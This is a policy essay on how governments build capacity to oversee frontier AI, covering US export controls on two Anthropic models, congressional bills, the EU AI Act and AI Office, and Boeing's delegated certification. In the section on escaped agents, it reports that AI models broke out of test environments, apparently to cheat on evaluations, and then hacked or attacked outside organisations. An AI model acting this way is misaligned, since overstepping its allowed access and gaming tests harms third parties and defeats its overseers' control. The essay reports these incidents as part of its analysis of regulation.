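Ten days after the president signed the order, the government restricted two Anthropic models by a different route. Anthropic had released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 on June 9. They share one underlying model, but Fable 5 was for the public and had strong safeguards against hacking, while Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and went to a small number of trusted partners. On June 12 Anthropic received a letter from the Commerce Department requiring a licence before any foreign national could use either model,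 even inside the United States. To comply, Anthropic switched both models off for everyone, according to its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026), published that day. Its *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), published on June 30, says the company had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time.

The government has not published the letter. Reuters, which saw a copy, reports in *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026) that Lutnick wrote that military intelligence users in China, Russia or other countries of concern might deploy the models. Anthropic says that the letter contained no specific details, and that the government offered only verbal evidence of a way to bypass Fable 5's safeguards.

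The technical evidence seems to have come from Amazon. Anthropic's June 30 post describes a report in which Amazon researchers prompted Fable 5 to identify several software vulnerabilities and to write code showing how to exploit one of them. Anthropic then gave the same tasks to other models. Many weaker models found the same vulnerabilities, and every model it tried could write the exploit, including its own small Haiku 4.5 and an open-weight Chinese model, Kimi K2.7. If this is right, denying a foreign spy access to Fable 5 would have achieved very little, because the spy could have used another model. But Anthropic had a large financial interest in reaching that conclusion.

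An independent government evaluation could have settled the matter, but it is unclear whether one existed. Jeffrey Kessler, the head of BIS, told a House committee in July that the decision "was based on our evaluation of the risks". When members asked whether BIS had done its own analysis, he said another part of Commerce did such assessments and named CAISI, as the centre was then called. S&P Global (2026) also reports his testimony that no other department had reviewed the decision, because this type of letter did not require review. When Lutnick withdrew the controls on June 30, the announcement quoted in Fox Business' *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions* credited an evaluation by BIS.

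Anthropic says that CAISI tested Fable 5's safeguards before and after the company improved them and agreed that they were "extraordinarily strong". A person close to Anthropic told Reuters that the government had tested Fable 5 before its release and approved it. CAISI has published no evaluation that confirms or contradicts either account.

In *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations* (2026), four members of the House, two from each party, asked Lutnick which technical evaluations lay behind the letter, who had carried them out, and whether other models that remained on sale had the same ability. Those are the right questions for judging the decision, and there is still no public answer to them.

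The legal basis was uncertain too. An expert told Reuters that Commerce had never used this power before. People normally use an AI model over the internet while the software stays on American servers, and export rules had not generally treated this remote use as an export. BIS had long taken the same position on rented computing power. Rozenshtein (2026), in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, nevertheless called the legal authority plausible but the facts unclear. An Anthropic customer sued on June 23, a week before the government lifted the order.

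Anthropic got the models back by training a new classifier, a smaller AI system that screens requests. It blocks the technique in Amazon's report more than 99% of the time, but it also blocks harmless programming work more often. The government therefore got the product changed within three weeks, which a testing body without legal powers could not have guaranteed. But to do so, it took away a product that hundreds of millions of people could use, over a fault that may have been minor.

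Rasser (2026), in *America Needs an Off-Ramp Between Doing Nothing and Shutting AI Down*, argues that the government had no trusted procedure to check a claim like Amazon's and choose a proportionate response. Rasser wants Congress to create a review agency with its own legal powers and enough money. Industry could capture such an agency, or a president could misuse it, but Rasser replies that this danger already exists when one company's unverified claim about a rival's product can lead to a worldwide shutdown. Relations between Anthropic and the administration were also very bad at the time, because the company had refused some military uses of its models. Without a published technical case, nobody can rule out that the bad relations influenced the decision.

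The episode also changed what "voluntary" means in the June order. Kessler told the House committee that companies now knew BIS had "tools at our disposal" if they did not follow the order's procedure. That threat may well persuade developers to take part, but a company that cooperates only to avoid an unpredictable shutdown has little idea what standard it must meet.

### What Congress has proposed

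As of early December 2026, Congress had passed no law giving a federal body power over the release of frontier models. The least ambitious proposal would only write the testing centre into law. The House Science Committee approved it unanimously on June 25, according to Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026). The bill would authorise $20 million a year through 2032 and limit the number of specially hired technical experts. Its sponsor, Representative Jay Obernolte, called that sum insufficient and proposed $100 million a year and no limit on experts, but he withdrew both amendments because nobody yet knew the right numbers.

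At $195,000 per person, $20 million would pay about 100 people and leave nothing for computing. A budget of $100 million would fund an institute slightly larger than Britain's. Like AISI, the centre would need engineers who can build and run tests, and specialists in fields such as biology and hacking. An authorisation only permits spending, so Congress would still have to provide the money each year.

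Transformer's December 2026 article *The strongest AI bills yet* describes three bigger proposals. Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require government approval before a company releases an advanced model. The SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft with one Republican backer, would put government evaluators inside AI companies and make developers liable when their models take unintended actions that harm third parties. It would also let the government require limits on how fast capabilities grow. Both proposals, along with the FRONTIER Act, which involves private verifiers, would create a regulator in the Commerce Department with power to block dangerous models. None of the three would override stronger state laws.

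Approving models before release would require enough testers to keep up with the companies. If developers submitted 40 models a year and each took ten people four weeks to test, the work would total 1,600 person-weeks, or about 35 full-time testers. The real number would have to be higher, because rival companies often release models at about the same time and waiting in a queue would cost them a lot of money. The regulator would also need lawyers and senior scientists who could explain a refusal and defend it in court, a skill AISI has not needed to develop.

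Evaluators inside companies would need to understand how developers train models and use them internally, as well as how to test a finished product. Placing two at each of eight companies would take only 16 people, but they would be hard to find, and the companies could easily hire them away. To limit regulatory capture, the regulator would have to rotate them and keep other experts at headquarters to check their work. The government would then see models during development, before a company had announced a release date and promised the product to customers. Limits on capability growth would require more staff to measure it in a way companies could not easily dispute. Most of the SAFE AI Act's measures would take 18 months to start, leaving some time to recruit.

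### Whether capacity should come first

Winter and Bullock argue in *Radical Optionality* that governments should prepare now to regulate AI but decide on most of the rules later. Nobody knows exactly what future AI will be able to do, so a detailed rule written today may prove harmful or useless. But a competent institution takes years to build, and a government that waits until the danger is obvious may have nobody able to respond. They think expertise would be valuable however AI develops, and that taxpayers would bear most of its cost, with very little burden on companies.

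OpenAI's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) proposes doing this in two stages. Congress would first give CAISI permanent legal status, faster hiring, competitive pay and access to classified computing. Once the centre was ready, the most capable models would have to go through its tests before release. The centre could only recommend changes, and if it did not finish testing in time, the developer could release the model without penalty.

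OpenAI has a plausible reason for the time limit, since an understaffed agency could otherwise hold up a useful product for months. But the limit would also mean that developers faced less testing if Congress gave the centre less money, so companies that disliked the tests would have a reason to lobby against its budget. OpenAI has publicly asked for a larger budget, though other developers might disagree, and OpenAI might change its position in a few years.

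The case for imposing duties early is that officials can learn some skills only through practice. They learn where to set a threshold by applying one to real models and dealing with the objections. Legal duties also require companies to hand over information they would rather keep, and give the agency grounds to ask Congress for money. Winter and Bullock accept part of this argument, since their list of early steps includes reporting requirements, which they expect to help governments develop expertise.

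AISI is the best evidence for building capacity first. It recruited more than 100 technical staff and learned to test frontier models without enforcing any rules. Its success required steady funding and companies willing to cooperate, and CAISI has had much less funding of that kind. CAISI also shows how easily a government can weaken a body that has no statutory duties, because no law required it to publish and it could therefore stop. BIS had the opposite problem in June. It had the legal power to shut down a model, but there was no published technical case for using that power.

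This favours starting with duties that a small staff can handle, such as requiring developers to report their own test results and give the centre access before release. Approval powers need many more people, and a regulator that used them badly in its first year might permanently lose public support. Congress could set a date for those powers to begin, so that a shortage of staff could not postpone them indefinitely. It would also have to decide what happens if the testers are not ready by then. OpenAI's rule would let the model go on sale untested, while a strict approval rule would keep it off the market until it had been tested.

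## The European Union's AI Act: a compute threshold and late technical standards

The European Union already has some of the powers that Congress is still debating. Its AI Act, published in July 2024, allows the European Commission (the EU's executive) to demand documents from the developers of general-purpose AI models, test the models, and order a dangerous one off the European market. But many of the Act's duties are broad. For example, a company that sells software for sorting job applications has to use data with "appropriate statistical properties". No one can enforce that phrase until someone decides what an engineer should measure and what result is good enough.

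For the most capable models, legislators wrote a single compute threshold into the AI Act and left much of the detail to a code of practice. For products such as hiring software, they relied on private bodies to write technical standards, but those bodies fell so far behind schedule that the EU postponed the legal requirements for these products.

### How the compute threshold works

The strictest duties for general-purpose models apply to those with "systemic risk", which roughly means those capable enough to cause harm on a very large scale. The law presumes that a model poses systemic risk if its training used more than 10^25 FLOP. The developer must then notify the Commission, test the model (partly by trying to make it misbehave), reduce the risks and report serious incidents. The developer may argue to the Commission that a model above the threshold does not pose systemic risk, and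 the Commission may add models that fall below it.

A developer can estimate the compute before training starts:

training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

A token is a word or a piece of a word. To predict one token, the model does about two operations per parameter, a multiplication and an addition. The training program then works out how to change each parameter to reduce the error, which takes about four more operations per parameter.

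A model with 200 billion parameters and 10 trillion training tokens therefore needs 6 × (2 × 10^11) × 10^13 = 1.2 × 10^25 FLOP, a fifth more than the threshold. Ten thousand H100s running at 40% of their peak speed would take about 35 days to train it. If the developer used 8 trillion tokens instead, the total would fall to 9.6 × 10^24 FLOP and the presumption would no longer apply, although the model would probably be almost as capable. Developers have the same reason to stay just below the threshold as Nvidia had to design chips just below the export limits.

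Many recent models use only some of their parameters for each token, and the formula counts only those. Training a model that uses 40 billion of its 600 billion parameters for each token would take 2.4 × 10^24 FLOP on 10 trillion tokens, about a quarter of the threshold.

Almost anyone can do this arithmetic, which helps a regulator short of engineers. But the Commission has to get the numbers from the developer and has no easy way to check them.

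### Why the number ages

American rules set the threshold ten times higher. President Biden's executive order of October 2023 required developers to report on models trained with more than 10^26 FLOP, until President Trump revoked the order in January 2025. California's SB 53, signed in September 2025, also uses 10^26. The same 10,000 H100s would take more than nine months to reach that threshold, while 100,000 would take about a month.

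Neither number marks a point at which models become dangerous. In *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025) discuss SB 1047, an earlier California bill that also used 10^26 and that the governor vetoed in 2024. They point out that no research had found models above that threshold especially likely to cause a catastrophe. Most of the bill's supporters defended the number as a rough way to cover the generation of models after GPT-4.

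A threshold like this gradually covers too many models, because computing gets cheaper and ordinary companies' models start to cross it. SB 1047's sponsors tried to prevent this by adding a second condition, that the training compute had cost at least $100 million. The threshold can also miss models it should cover. Suppose developers halve the compute needed for a given level of ability every year. After three years, a model as capable as one that used to need 10^25 FLOP would need an eighth as much, so the presumption would not apply.

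Training compute has also become a poorer guide to ability. In September 2024 OpenAI released o1, a model trained to reason at length before answering. The smaller o1-mini beat many frontier models at coding and mathematics, and Ball and Ramakrishnan think it almost certainly took less than 10^26 FLOP to train. Models like these do better when they reason for longer. At two operations per parameter per token, a model with 200 billion parameters uses about 4 × 10^14 FLOP to write 1,000 tokens and a hundred times as much to write 100,000. The longer answer may be much better, but the extra computation doesn't count towards the training total.

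Training is becoming harder to define. Developers used to spend about 99% of the compute on the first stage, in which the model learns to predict text. Ball and Ramakrishnan cite estimates that later stages took 10–20% by mid-2025. They ask whether a developer should count the compute used to generate artificial training data, to repeat work after a crash, or to try a technique that failed. If a model kept learning after its release, all of its use might count as training. The Commission's guidelines of July 2025 settle some of these questions, and generally count the compute used to generate artificial data. But a regulator would need engineers and access to a developer's records to check that the developer had followed the guidelines.

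The Commission can change the threshold without a new law, which would help as the price of compute falls. It would help less with a small model that becomes dangerous when someone runs it for long enough on a problem, because no training-compute threshold separates that model from the many harmless ones of the same size.

### Regulating the developer instead of the model

Ball and Ramakrishnan would rather regulate the companies. Their rules would apply to any developer that spent more than a certain amount each year on AI research or compute, and would cover the whole company. They could cover how it protects its algorithms from theft, or whether it watches for employees who might sabotage its safety systems. American law already regulates banks and insurers this way, partly because their products change quickly. Ball and Ramakrishnan expect five to ten companies in the United States to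 meet the threshold.

This approach would suit a government with few technical staff, because accountants can check spending more easily than engineers can reconstruct a training run. It would also cover a dangerous model the company had trained cheaply or not yet released. SB 53 partly takes this approach, since its heaviest duties apply only to frontier developers with annual revenue above $500 million.

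A spending threshold also has weaknesses. A company could divide its research among affiliates or classify some of it as something else, and legislators would have to raise the figure as budgets grew. The most serious gap is that the threshold would miss a small company that found a much cheaper way to build a dangerous model. Ball and Ramakrishnan do not want to abandon rules about models entirely. A government could combine such rules with a spending threshold by covering all large developers and keeping the power to add a small one whose model did unusually well in dangerous-capability tests, but it would then have to run those tests.

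### The standards that came late

The Act classes hiring software as "high-risk", along with AI systems used in education, finance and critical infrastructure. Companies that make such systems must manage their risks, check their data and keep records. To show that they have done this well enough, they can follow a harmonised standard, a technical document that the Commission has requested. Regulators then presume that the product complies with the law. A company may use another method, but must then show that the method is good enough.

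The Commission sends its requests to two private associations, CEN and CENELEC, whose members are national standards organisations. For AI, they set up a joint committee called JTC 21. The national organisations send experts to draft the text. Many of them come from companies that make AI or advise on it, and others from universities and public bodies. Consumer groups and trade unions can also take part, but few of them can pay someone to attend technical meetings for years. The national organisations vote on the finished draft. The legal presumption begins only after the Commission has accepted the standard and listed it in the EU's official journal.

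European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline last updated in October 2026, records long delays in writing the technical standards. In May 2023, the Commission asked for the high-risk standards by April 2025. CEN and CENELEC missed that deadline and a second one in August 2025. The first standard, on how companies should manage quality, came out in October 2026, almost three and a half years after the request. The others were still in progress.

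The high-risk duties were due to begin in August 2026, when companies would have had to comply without any finished standards. The EU postponed them in a 2026 law called the Digital Omnibus on AI, citing the late standards as one reason. The duties now begin on December 2, 2027 for stand-alone systems such as hiring software, and on August 2, 2028 for AI built into products that have their own safety laws.

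Some of the delay comes from getting many organisations to agree, but the subject is also hard. For example, it is hard to define "appropriate statistical properties". If 100 men and 100 women apply for a job, and 40 of the men and 20 of the women are qualified, a perfectly accurate program would select 40 men and 20 women. To select 30 of each, it would have to reject ten qualified men and accept ten unqualified women. Both results are fair by some definition, and Reuel, Soder and colleagues (2024) observed in *Position* that there is no accepted method for choosing between such definitions.

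Raposo (2026), in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, argues that the Omnibus only postponed the problem, because the Act's demands on high-risk systems were excessive and remain so. If that is right, the standards will not solve the problem when they arrive, since they can only explain how to meet the demands. A supporter of the Act could answer that the duties will be much less of a burden once companies know exactly what to do. Neither side can test this until more standards exist. If the committee is late again, legislators will have to decide in 2027 whether to enforce the duties without standards or postpone them a second time.

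### The argument for private standards

In *Taking Standards Seriously*, Mueller and Yoo (2025) argue that voluntary standards from private bodies would govern AI better than traditional regulation, including the AI Act. They call such standards a "second-best" solution and ask critics to compare them with regulation as it really works, with its own delays and mistakes.

Mueller and Yoo see four advantages in private standards. Several standards can compete, so companies can find out which works best. The people who write them know the technology, and a wide range of groups can take part. Private bodies can revise a standard more quickly than a legislature can amend a law. Standards can also easily apply across borders, where a regulator usually has no authority. Mueller and Yoo accept that industry may capture the process and that nobody has to follow the standards, but they think better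 rules for the standards bodies, with some government support, could reduce both problems.

JTC 21's record counts against the claim about speed, because CEN and CENELEC are private bodies that draw on outside experts, and they missed their deadlines by more than a year. Mueller and Yoo could fairly reply that they have a different kind of standard-setting in mind. The committee had to turn a long statute into one set of standards for all of Europe that the Commission would accept, while engineers working on a voluntary standard can publish something modest and improve it later.

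The best examples of private standards come from the internet and mobile phones, where they have worked very well. A phone maker has a strong reason to follow a wireless standard, because otherwise its phones can't connect to the network. But an AI developer that ignores a safety standard still has a working model, and may have finished it sooner. If the model causes harm, much of it may fall on people who are not the developer's customers. Private standards are therefore most promising where customers can see the benefit and will pay for it, for instance in the security of a company's own data.

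The European system was supposed to supply the missing incentive. Following a harmonised standard is voluntary, but it gives a company legal protection, and a company that does not follow one has more to prove. The system gives private experts a large part in writing public rules, so a government that adopts it also takes on the risk of delay and capture that Mueller and Yoo describe.

### The Code of Practice

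The Commission had not requested any standards for general-purpose models as of October 2026. Developers of these models rely instead on a Code of Practice, which took much less time to write. Thirteen independent experts, mostly academics, led the drafting, and about 1,000 people from companies, universities, governments and campaign groups could comment. Drafting began at the end of September 2024. The Commission published the final text on July 10, 2025, ten weeks after the legal deadline but three weeks before the duties began to apply.

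The Code has chapters on transparency, copyright, and safety and security. The safety and security chapter applies to models with systemic risk and is mostly a planning rule of the kind Coglianese and Lazer describe. The developer writes down how it will identify serious risks, what level of risk it will accept, and what it will do if a model exceeds that level. *Europe Says Its AI Rules Are Enough* (Soares, 2026) lists some of the commitments, which require signatories to reassess the risks after a serious incident, report cyber incidents, and add safeguards when a risk is no longer acceptable.

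The Commission's first list of signatories, published in August 2025, included OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Amazon and the French company Mistral. Elon Musk's company xAI signed only the safety chapter. Meta refused to sign, saying that the Code created legal uncertainty and went further than the Act. Meta must still obey the Act and show in some other way that it does.

A small group of drafters could work faster than a committee that needed national votes. The Code was also easier to write because it leaves many decisions to the developers. It carries less legal weight than a standard. European Parliament Research notes that only companies that follow a harmonised standard are presumed to have complied, so a developer that follows the Code may still have to defend its choices.

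### Missing tools and unchecked claims

In 2024 the people who would have to apply these rules lacked much of the necessary technology. Reuel and colleagues compared policy documents from the EU, the United States and China with what researchers could do. The Act required developers to evaluate their models with "standardised protocols and tools reflecting the state of the art", but for many risks no evaluation existed. Researchers often disagreed about whether the existing tests measured the right thing. They also had no method for verifying whether someone was training a large model.

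Testing has improved much since then. A European regulator that wants to measure hacking or biological dangers can now start from the tests of Britain's AI Security Institute. Methods for checking what developers report about their own training have improved much less. In November 2026 three civil-society groups, joined by researchers and two members of the European Parliament, complained in an open letter to EU leaders that the most demanding duties depend on what developers declare about themselves. They asked the EU to build the capacity to verify claims about compute and test results, according to a summary in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026).

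Some of the progress may not last. The Commission recently asked OpenAI and Anthropic about reports that new frontier models are becoming harder to monitor.

### The AI Office and its staff

The AI Office, a part of the Commission, enforces the rules for general-purpose models. It has more than 140 staff, according to a parliamentary reply by Henna Virkkunen, the EU's technology chief (Agence Europe, *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission’s AI Office*). More than 40 of them work in the AI safety unit, most with technical backgrounds, particularly in cybersecurity. In July, *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026) gave a slightly lower figure for the unit. The unit is less than half the size of Britain's institute but has to supervise the same companies under a binding law.

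Transformer's *Hiring struggles are plaguing the EU AI Office* reports that the office has struggled to hire, although it attracted some well-known researchers to its safety unit and recruited 27 "technology specialists" in two early rounds. The safety unit and the unit that handles compliance together have 71 people, according to Politis' *EU Begins Enforcing New AI Act Rules as Commission Expands Staffing*. The Commission expects to add about 40 posts across the two units in 2027, bringing the total to about 110. The campaign group Pour Demain wants at least 160 people supervising general-purpose models by 2030, a figure cited in Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* The article adds that few outside evaluators are qualified to test frontier models, so the AI Office could not easily contract out the testing.

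The EU's powers over these developers took effect on August 2, 2026. They include fines of up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher (Stan, 2026, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*). The 3% limit applies to companies with a turnover above €500 million, so one with €20 billion could be fined up to €600 million.

On August 24 the AI Office sent developers its first formal requests for information, with extra questions for those whose models carry systemic risk. Mätzler, a lawyer who represents developers, reports in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* that the office also opened channels for complaints and whistleblowers and appointed a lead scientific adviser to support model testing. Mätzler describes the earlier relationship as very cooperative and thinks the office now expects companies to have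 their documents ready. Requesting information is a sensible use of a small staff, since the companies do most of the work. Whistleblowers may be especially valuable, because an employee can reveal a false answer that no outside engineer could detect.

### The escaped agents and the research exemption

The AI Office soon had more serious incidents to deal with. In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that two of its models had broken out of a test environment, reached the internet through an unknown flaw in another company's software, and hacked Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models. Stan reports that the models were trying to cheat on their evaluation. Anthropic said that a Claude model had reached the internet during testing and attacked three organisations. In September Google reported a similar case involving Gemini.

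OpenAI and Anthropic voluntarily gave the AI Office documents. The office found them insufficient and sent formal requests, according to Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026), as relayed in Constantin's *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (2026). The Commission later asked how many incidents there had been, whether they had affected anyone in the EU, and what the companies had changed as a result.

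On December 4, Bloomberg reported that the Commission was preparing formal investigations of OpenAI and Anthropic and might open them that month or in January. A spokesperson said only that the Commission was assessing the companies' replies (Stanciuc, 2026, *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*).

The Act may not apply to these incidents. Article 2(8) exempts "any research, testing or development activity" on a model before its developer puts it on the market or into service, and the models were in testing when they escaped. The Commission, however, says the duty to assess and reduce systemic risk applies "across the entire lifecycle of the model", beginning with the main training run. People familiar with the matter told Bloomberg that the incidents could count as a failure to assess risk during internal research.

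Gianmarco Gori, a legal researcher in Brussels whom Soares interviewed, explains that the text causes trouble because the Act is a product law, built around the moment when a company puts something on the market. Such a law works well for a toaster, which is harmless during development, but an AI agent can do damage before anyone has sold it.

The exemption for testing before release would not cover later tests of a model that a company had already released, and Stan describes one of the two OpenAI models as the company's flagship. Apollo Research, a group that studies dangerous behaviour in AI, argues that the Act could also apply once a company starts using a model internally, even before selling it. But a model that its developer was only testing would probably still fall outside the Act, and some lawmakers and lawyers quoted by MLex (2026) wonder whether the EU should amend the law.

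Brando Benifei, who led the Parliament's negotiations on the Act, thinks the AI Office has enough legal power but needs more money, expertise and political support. Harshvardhan Pandit of Trinity College Dublin is less sure that the Office's strongest power, ordering a model off the market, would help. The developer can say that it has fixed the fault or replaced the model. Pandit suggests checking whether the companies kept their promises under the Code, and perhaps keeping models off the internet during tests until the developer has solved the problem.

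One possible violation, a missing incident report, would be much simpler to prove. Soares writes that OpenAI did not submit a report required under the Act about an incident in May, when its models escaped a test and interacted with RubyGems, a public software library. Officials could establish that no report arrived without understanding how the models escaped. At its present size, the AI Office could handle such a case more easily than a dispute over whether a developer's safety tests were good enough, though the case would do less to prevent another escape.

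More staff would not close the gap in the law. A law that regulated large developers, as Ball and Ramakrishnan propose, could cover their testing without anyone having to decide when a model had reached the market. The EU could also narrow the exemption. It passed the Digital Omnibus, which postponed duties, fairly quickly, but an amendment that added duties would probably meet more resistance. Worries about competitiveness have already slowed the Act, according to a New York Times report summarised in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #112* (Uuk, 2026).

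## Inspectors paid by the inspected: Boeing's 737 MAX and the Gujarat audit experiment

A regulator with too few engineers can let other people do the checking. The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) lets Boeing's own engineers approve parts of its aircraft on the government's behalf. In the Indian state of Gujarat, factories hire private auditors to measure their pollution and report it to the state. Both arrangements give inspectors a reason to please the companies they inspect. Boeing's 737 MAX is the best-known failure of such a system. In Gujarat, researchers ran an experiment to see whether they could fix one.

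### Boeing engineers acting for the FAA

The FAA certifies the design of every new American airliner, and each finished plane also needs a certificate that it is fit to fly. Federal law lets the FAA delegate much of this work to qualified private people. Under a programme called Organization Designation Authorization, Boeing picks some of its own engineers to act for the FAA, and it pays and manages them. They examine calculations and test results to decide whether parts of a design meet the FAA's rules. The FAA chooses which decisions to keep for itself. Under an older arrangement, the FAA appointed the engineers itself and dealt with them directly.

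One FAA office supervised Boeing's engineers and made the decisions that the FAA had not delegated to Boeing. For the 737 MAX, the office delegated a high percentage of the approvals to Boeing, according to the Joint Authorities Technical Review's *Boeing 737 MAX Flight Control System* (2019). The FAA had commissioned this review from a panel of specialists at the FAA, NASA and nine foreign aviation authorities.

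### How MCAS grew

The 737 MAX, approved in March 2017, was an update of a plane that the FAA's engineers had first certified in 1967. The MAX had larger engines in a different position, which tended to push the nose up in some conditions. If the nose rises too far, the wings lose lift and the plane stalls. Boeing added software called the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS), which automatically pushed the nose down by tilting the horizontal stabiliser, the small wing at the tail.

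Boeing originally intended MCAS for tight turns at high speed. Test flights then showed that the plane also handled unacceptably near a stall at low speed, so Boeing extended the software to cover that too. Because the stabiliser has less effect at low speed, Boeing raised the limit on each MCAS movement from 0.6 degrees to 2.5. At 0.27 degrees a second, the full movement took about nine seconds. If the pilots corrected it, MCAS could activate again.

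The MCAS software relied on one of the plane's two angle-of-attack sensors, which measure the angle between the wing and the oncoming air. A single broken sensor could therefore make MCAS push down the nose of a plane that was flying normally.

Boeing may have briefed some FAA staff on MCAS, but the Joint Authorities Technical Review found that the FAA's engineers could not have learned from the documents Boeing submitted how far the software could move the tail or which sensors it used. Boeing did not update some of these documents when it extended MCAS to low speeds. The description of MCAS was scattered across several documents, many of them revisions of paperwork for the previous 737. The FAA received only a summary of the hazard analysis, too late to influence the design, while the details stayed in Boeing's internal files.

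Even with the full analysis, the FAA would have needed skilled staff to challenge it. Boeing had to show that the probability of a hazardous MCAS failure was at most 1 in 10 million. It multiplied the probability of the failure by 1 in 1,000, an official figure for how often a plane flies in certain unusual conditions. MCAS could therefore pass even if the probability of the failure was 1 in 10,000. The review panel called this approach non-standard and thought the figure was meant for choosing test flights.

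Some of Boeing's delegated engineers knew more about MCAS than the FAA did. *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure, 2020) reports that one of them agreed in 2013 to a plan to describe MCAS as part of an existing system, which would avoid extra certification work and pilot training. In 2016 a delegated engineer raised questions within Boeing about faulty sensor data and repeated MCAS activation but did not pass them on to the FAA, and Boeing did not change the design adequately.

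Boeing also ran a simulator test in which one of its pilots took more than ten seconds to respond to an unexpected MCAS activation and found the result "catastrophic". Federal guidance assumed that pilots would respond within four seconds. No rule required Boeing to tell the FAA about this test.

### The two crashes

On October 29, 2018, a Lion Air 737 MAX took off from Jakarta with a faulty sensor. MCAS pushed the nose down more than 20 times while the pilots tried to bring it back up, and the plane crashed into the Java Sea, killing all 189 people on board. The same fault had appeared on the plane's previous flight, but a third pilot riding in the cockpit told the crew to flip two switches that cut power to the stabiliser, and they landed safely. That flight's captain did not mention the switches in the maintenance log, and the pilots' manual did not explain MCAS.

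Nine days later the FAA ordered airlines to add emergency instructions to the flight manual but let the MAX keep flying. On March 10, 2019, another faulty sensor triggered MCAS four times on an Ethiopian Airlines flight, which crashed six minutes after leaving Addis Ababa. All 157 people on board died, bringing the total to 346. The FAA grounded the MAX three days later, after China, the European Union and Canada had already done so. FAA (2021), the agency's own later review, lists the reliance on one sensor and MCAS's repeated commands as the first two safety issues.

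### Staff, information and pressure

The FAA had the legal power to keep the decisions about MCAS for itself, but it was short of people and information. The Joint Authorities Technical Review concluded that the oversight office may have had too few specialists on the project, and that some of its engineers had limited experience of key technical matters. The FAA also had very few experts on how pilots interact with automated systems. The panel heard of signs of undue pressure on the Boeing engineers acting for the government, and recommended that they be able to talk to FAA engineers without fear of punishment.

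In a report written by its Democratic staff, the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure blamed the FAA's managers more directly. It attributed the agency's weak oversight to regulatory capture and described cases in which managers overruled their own technical experts at Boeing's request. In a draft internal survey, 43% of the FAA safety employees who responded thought the agency delegated too much to industry. Boeing was also under heavy pressure to catch up with a new Airbus model and avoid extra costs and delays.

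The international panel did not go as far, saying that heavy delegation "does not in itself compromise safety" if the FAA stays involved. The two accounts are compatible. More engineers would have helped with the first problem, but only if their managers did not then side with Boeing.

### The 2020 law and the missing bolts

Congress changed the system in December 2020 with the Aircraft Certification, Safety, and Accountability Act. Manufacturers now have to disclose safety-critical information, including about systems that can change a plane's flight path without the pilot's command. The FAA approves each engineer a company selects to act on the agency's behalf, and can fine managers who interfere with those engineers. Before it delegates decisions about a critical new design feature, the FAA has to check the company's assumptions about how pilots will react. These changes directly address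 what went wrong with MCAS, but the FAA still needs enough experts to carry them out.

In January 2024 a door plug, a panel covering an unused doorway, blew off an Alaska Airlines MAX 9 in mid-air. Everyone survived. Investigators found that workers at Boeing's factory had opened the plug during a repair and closed it without the four bolts that held it in place. Boeing had no record of the work.

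Delegation does not explain why nobody noticed the missing bolts. The FAA took over certifying individual MAX planes from Boeing in 2019, so the government had passed this plane as fit to fly. A final inspection is unlikely to find missing bolts behind a cabin wall, whoever does it. An inspector would have had a better chance on the factory floor, or by checking whether Boeing recorded its repairs.

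The FAA then limited Boeing to 38 MAX planes a month. It has since returned much of Boeing's authority. In September 2025 it let Boeing certify individual 737 MAX and 787 planes in alternate weeks, while FAA inspectors certified them in the other weeks, and in July 2026 it let Boeing certify all of them again. The FAA said that the two sets of inspectors had produced "comparable production quality findings" (Shepardson, 2026, *FAA restores Boeing authority to certify 737 MAX, 787 planes*). This is useful evidence, but Boeing's inspectors knew that the FAA was comparing results, and they may be less careful when it stops.

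FAA inspectors will continue to oversee the factories. They are supposed to spend more time looking for defects earlier in production (Funk, *FAA says Boeing can resume self-certifying its jets as airworthy*, 2026), which would make sense after the door-plug failure. The monthly limit had risen to 47 planes by that summer. Boeing still needs the FAA's approval for new designs and factories. The FAA approved the larger MAX 10 in October after thousands of hours of test flights (OPB, *FAA clears the way for airlines to put Boeing's long-delayed 737 Max*, 2026). Boeing had once expected to deliver the first one in 2023. The approval also triggered new safety requirements for the rest of the MAX fleet (Ryan, *FAA Certifies Boeing 737 MAX 10*, 2026). In November Boeing still had to complete an FAA audit before delivering planes from a new production line (Johnsson and Ostrower, *Boeing clears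 key regulatory hurdle*, 2026).

### The case for delegation

Flying became much safer during the decades when the FAA delegated this work. The Joint Authorities Technical Review cites a five-year worldwide average of one fatal airliner crash for every 2.5 to 3 million flights, and only one airline passenger death in the United States in more than ten years. Most aviation authorities also delegate, because delegating gives them access to experts they could not employ themselves.

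Daniel Elwell, then the FAA's acting head, told senators in March 2019 that the agency would need roughly 10,000 more employees and another $1.8 billion to do all the certification work itself. The people who best understand a new Boeing design would still work for Boeing. Elwell was defending the agency's own system, so his estimate may be high, but even a much lower figure would mean hiring thousands of engineers.

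The safety record is weaker evidence for delegation than it looks, because better engines, pilot training and air traffic control also reduced accidents, and nearly every authority delegates, so there is little to compare the system with. The record does show that flying can be very safe under delegation. Delegation probably works best for familiar parts, where engineers have decades of accident reports and detailed rules to guide them. MCAS was an unfamiliar use of software, and its design changed after the first review. Other aviation authorities tell companies in published guidelines to bring them anything critical or new, and applying a rule like that would take far fewer than 10,000 people.

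### Gujarat's ordinary audits

Boeing's engineers are an extreme case because they inspect their own employer. An outside auditor has other clients and might be more independent. Gujarat's pollution regulator, which oversees about 20,000 industrial plants, has relied on outside auditors since 1996, when the state's High Court decided that government inspections were not working. Plants with high pollution potential must submit an audit every year. An auditor visits for about a day in each of three seasons, measures the pollution and reports the results to the plant and the regulator.

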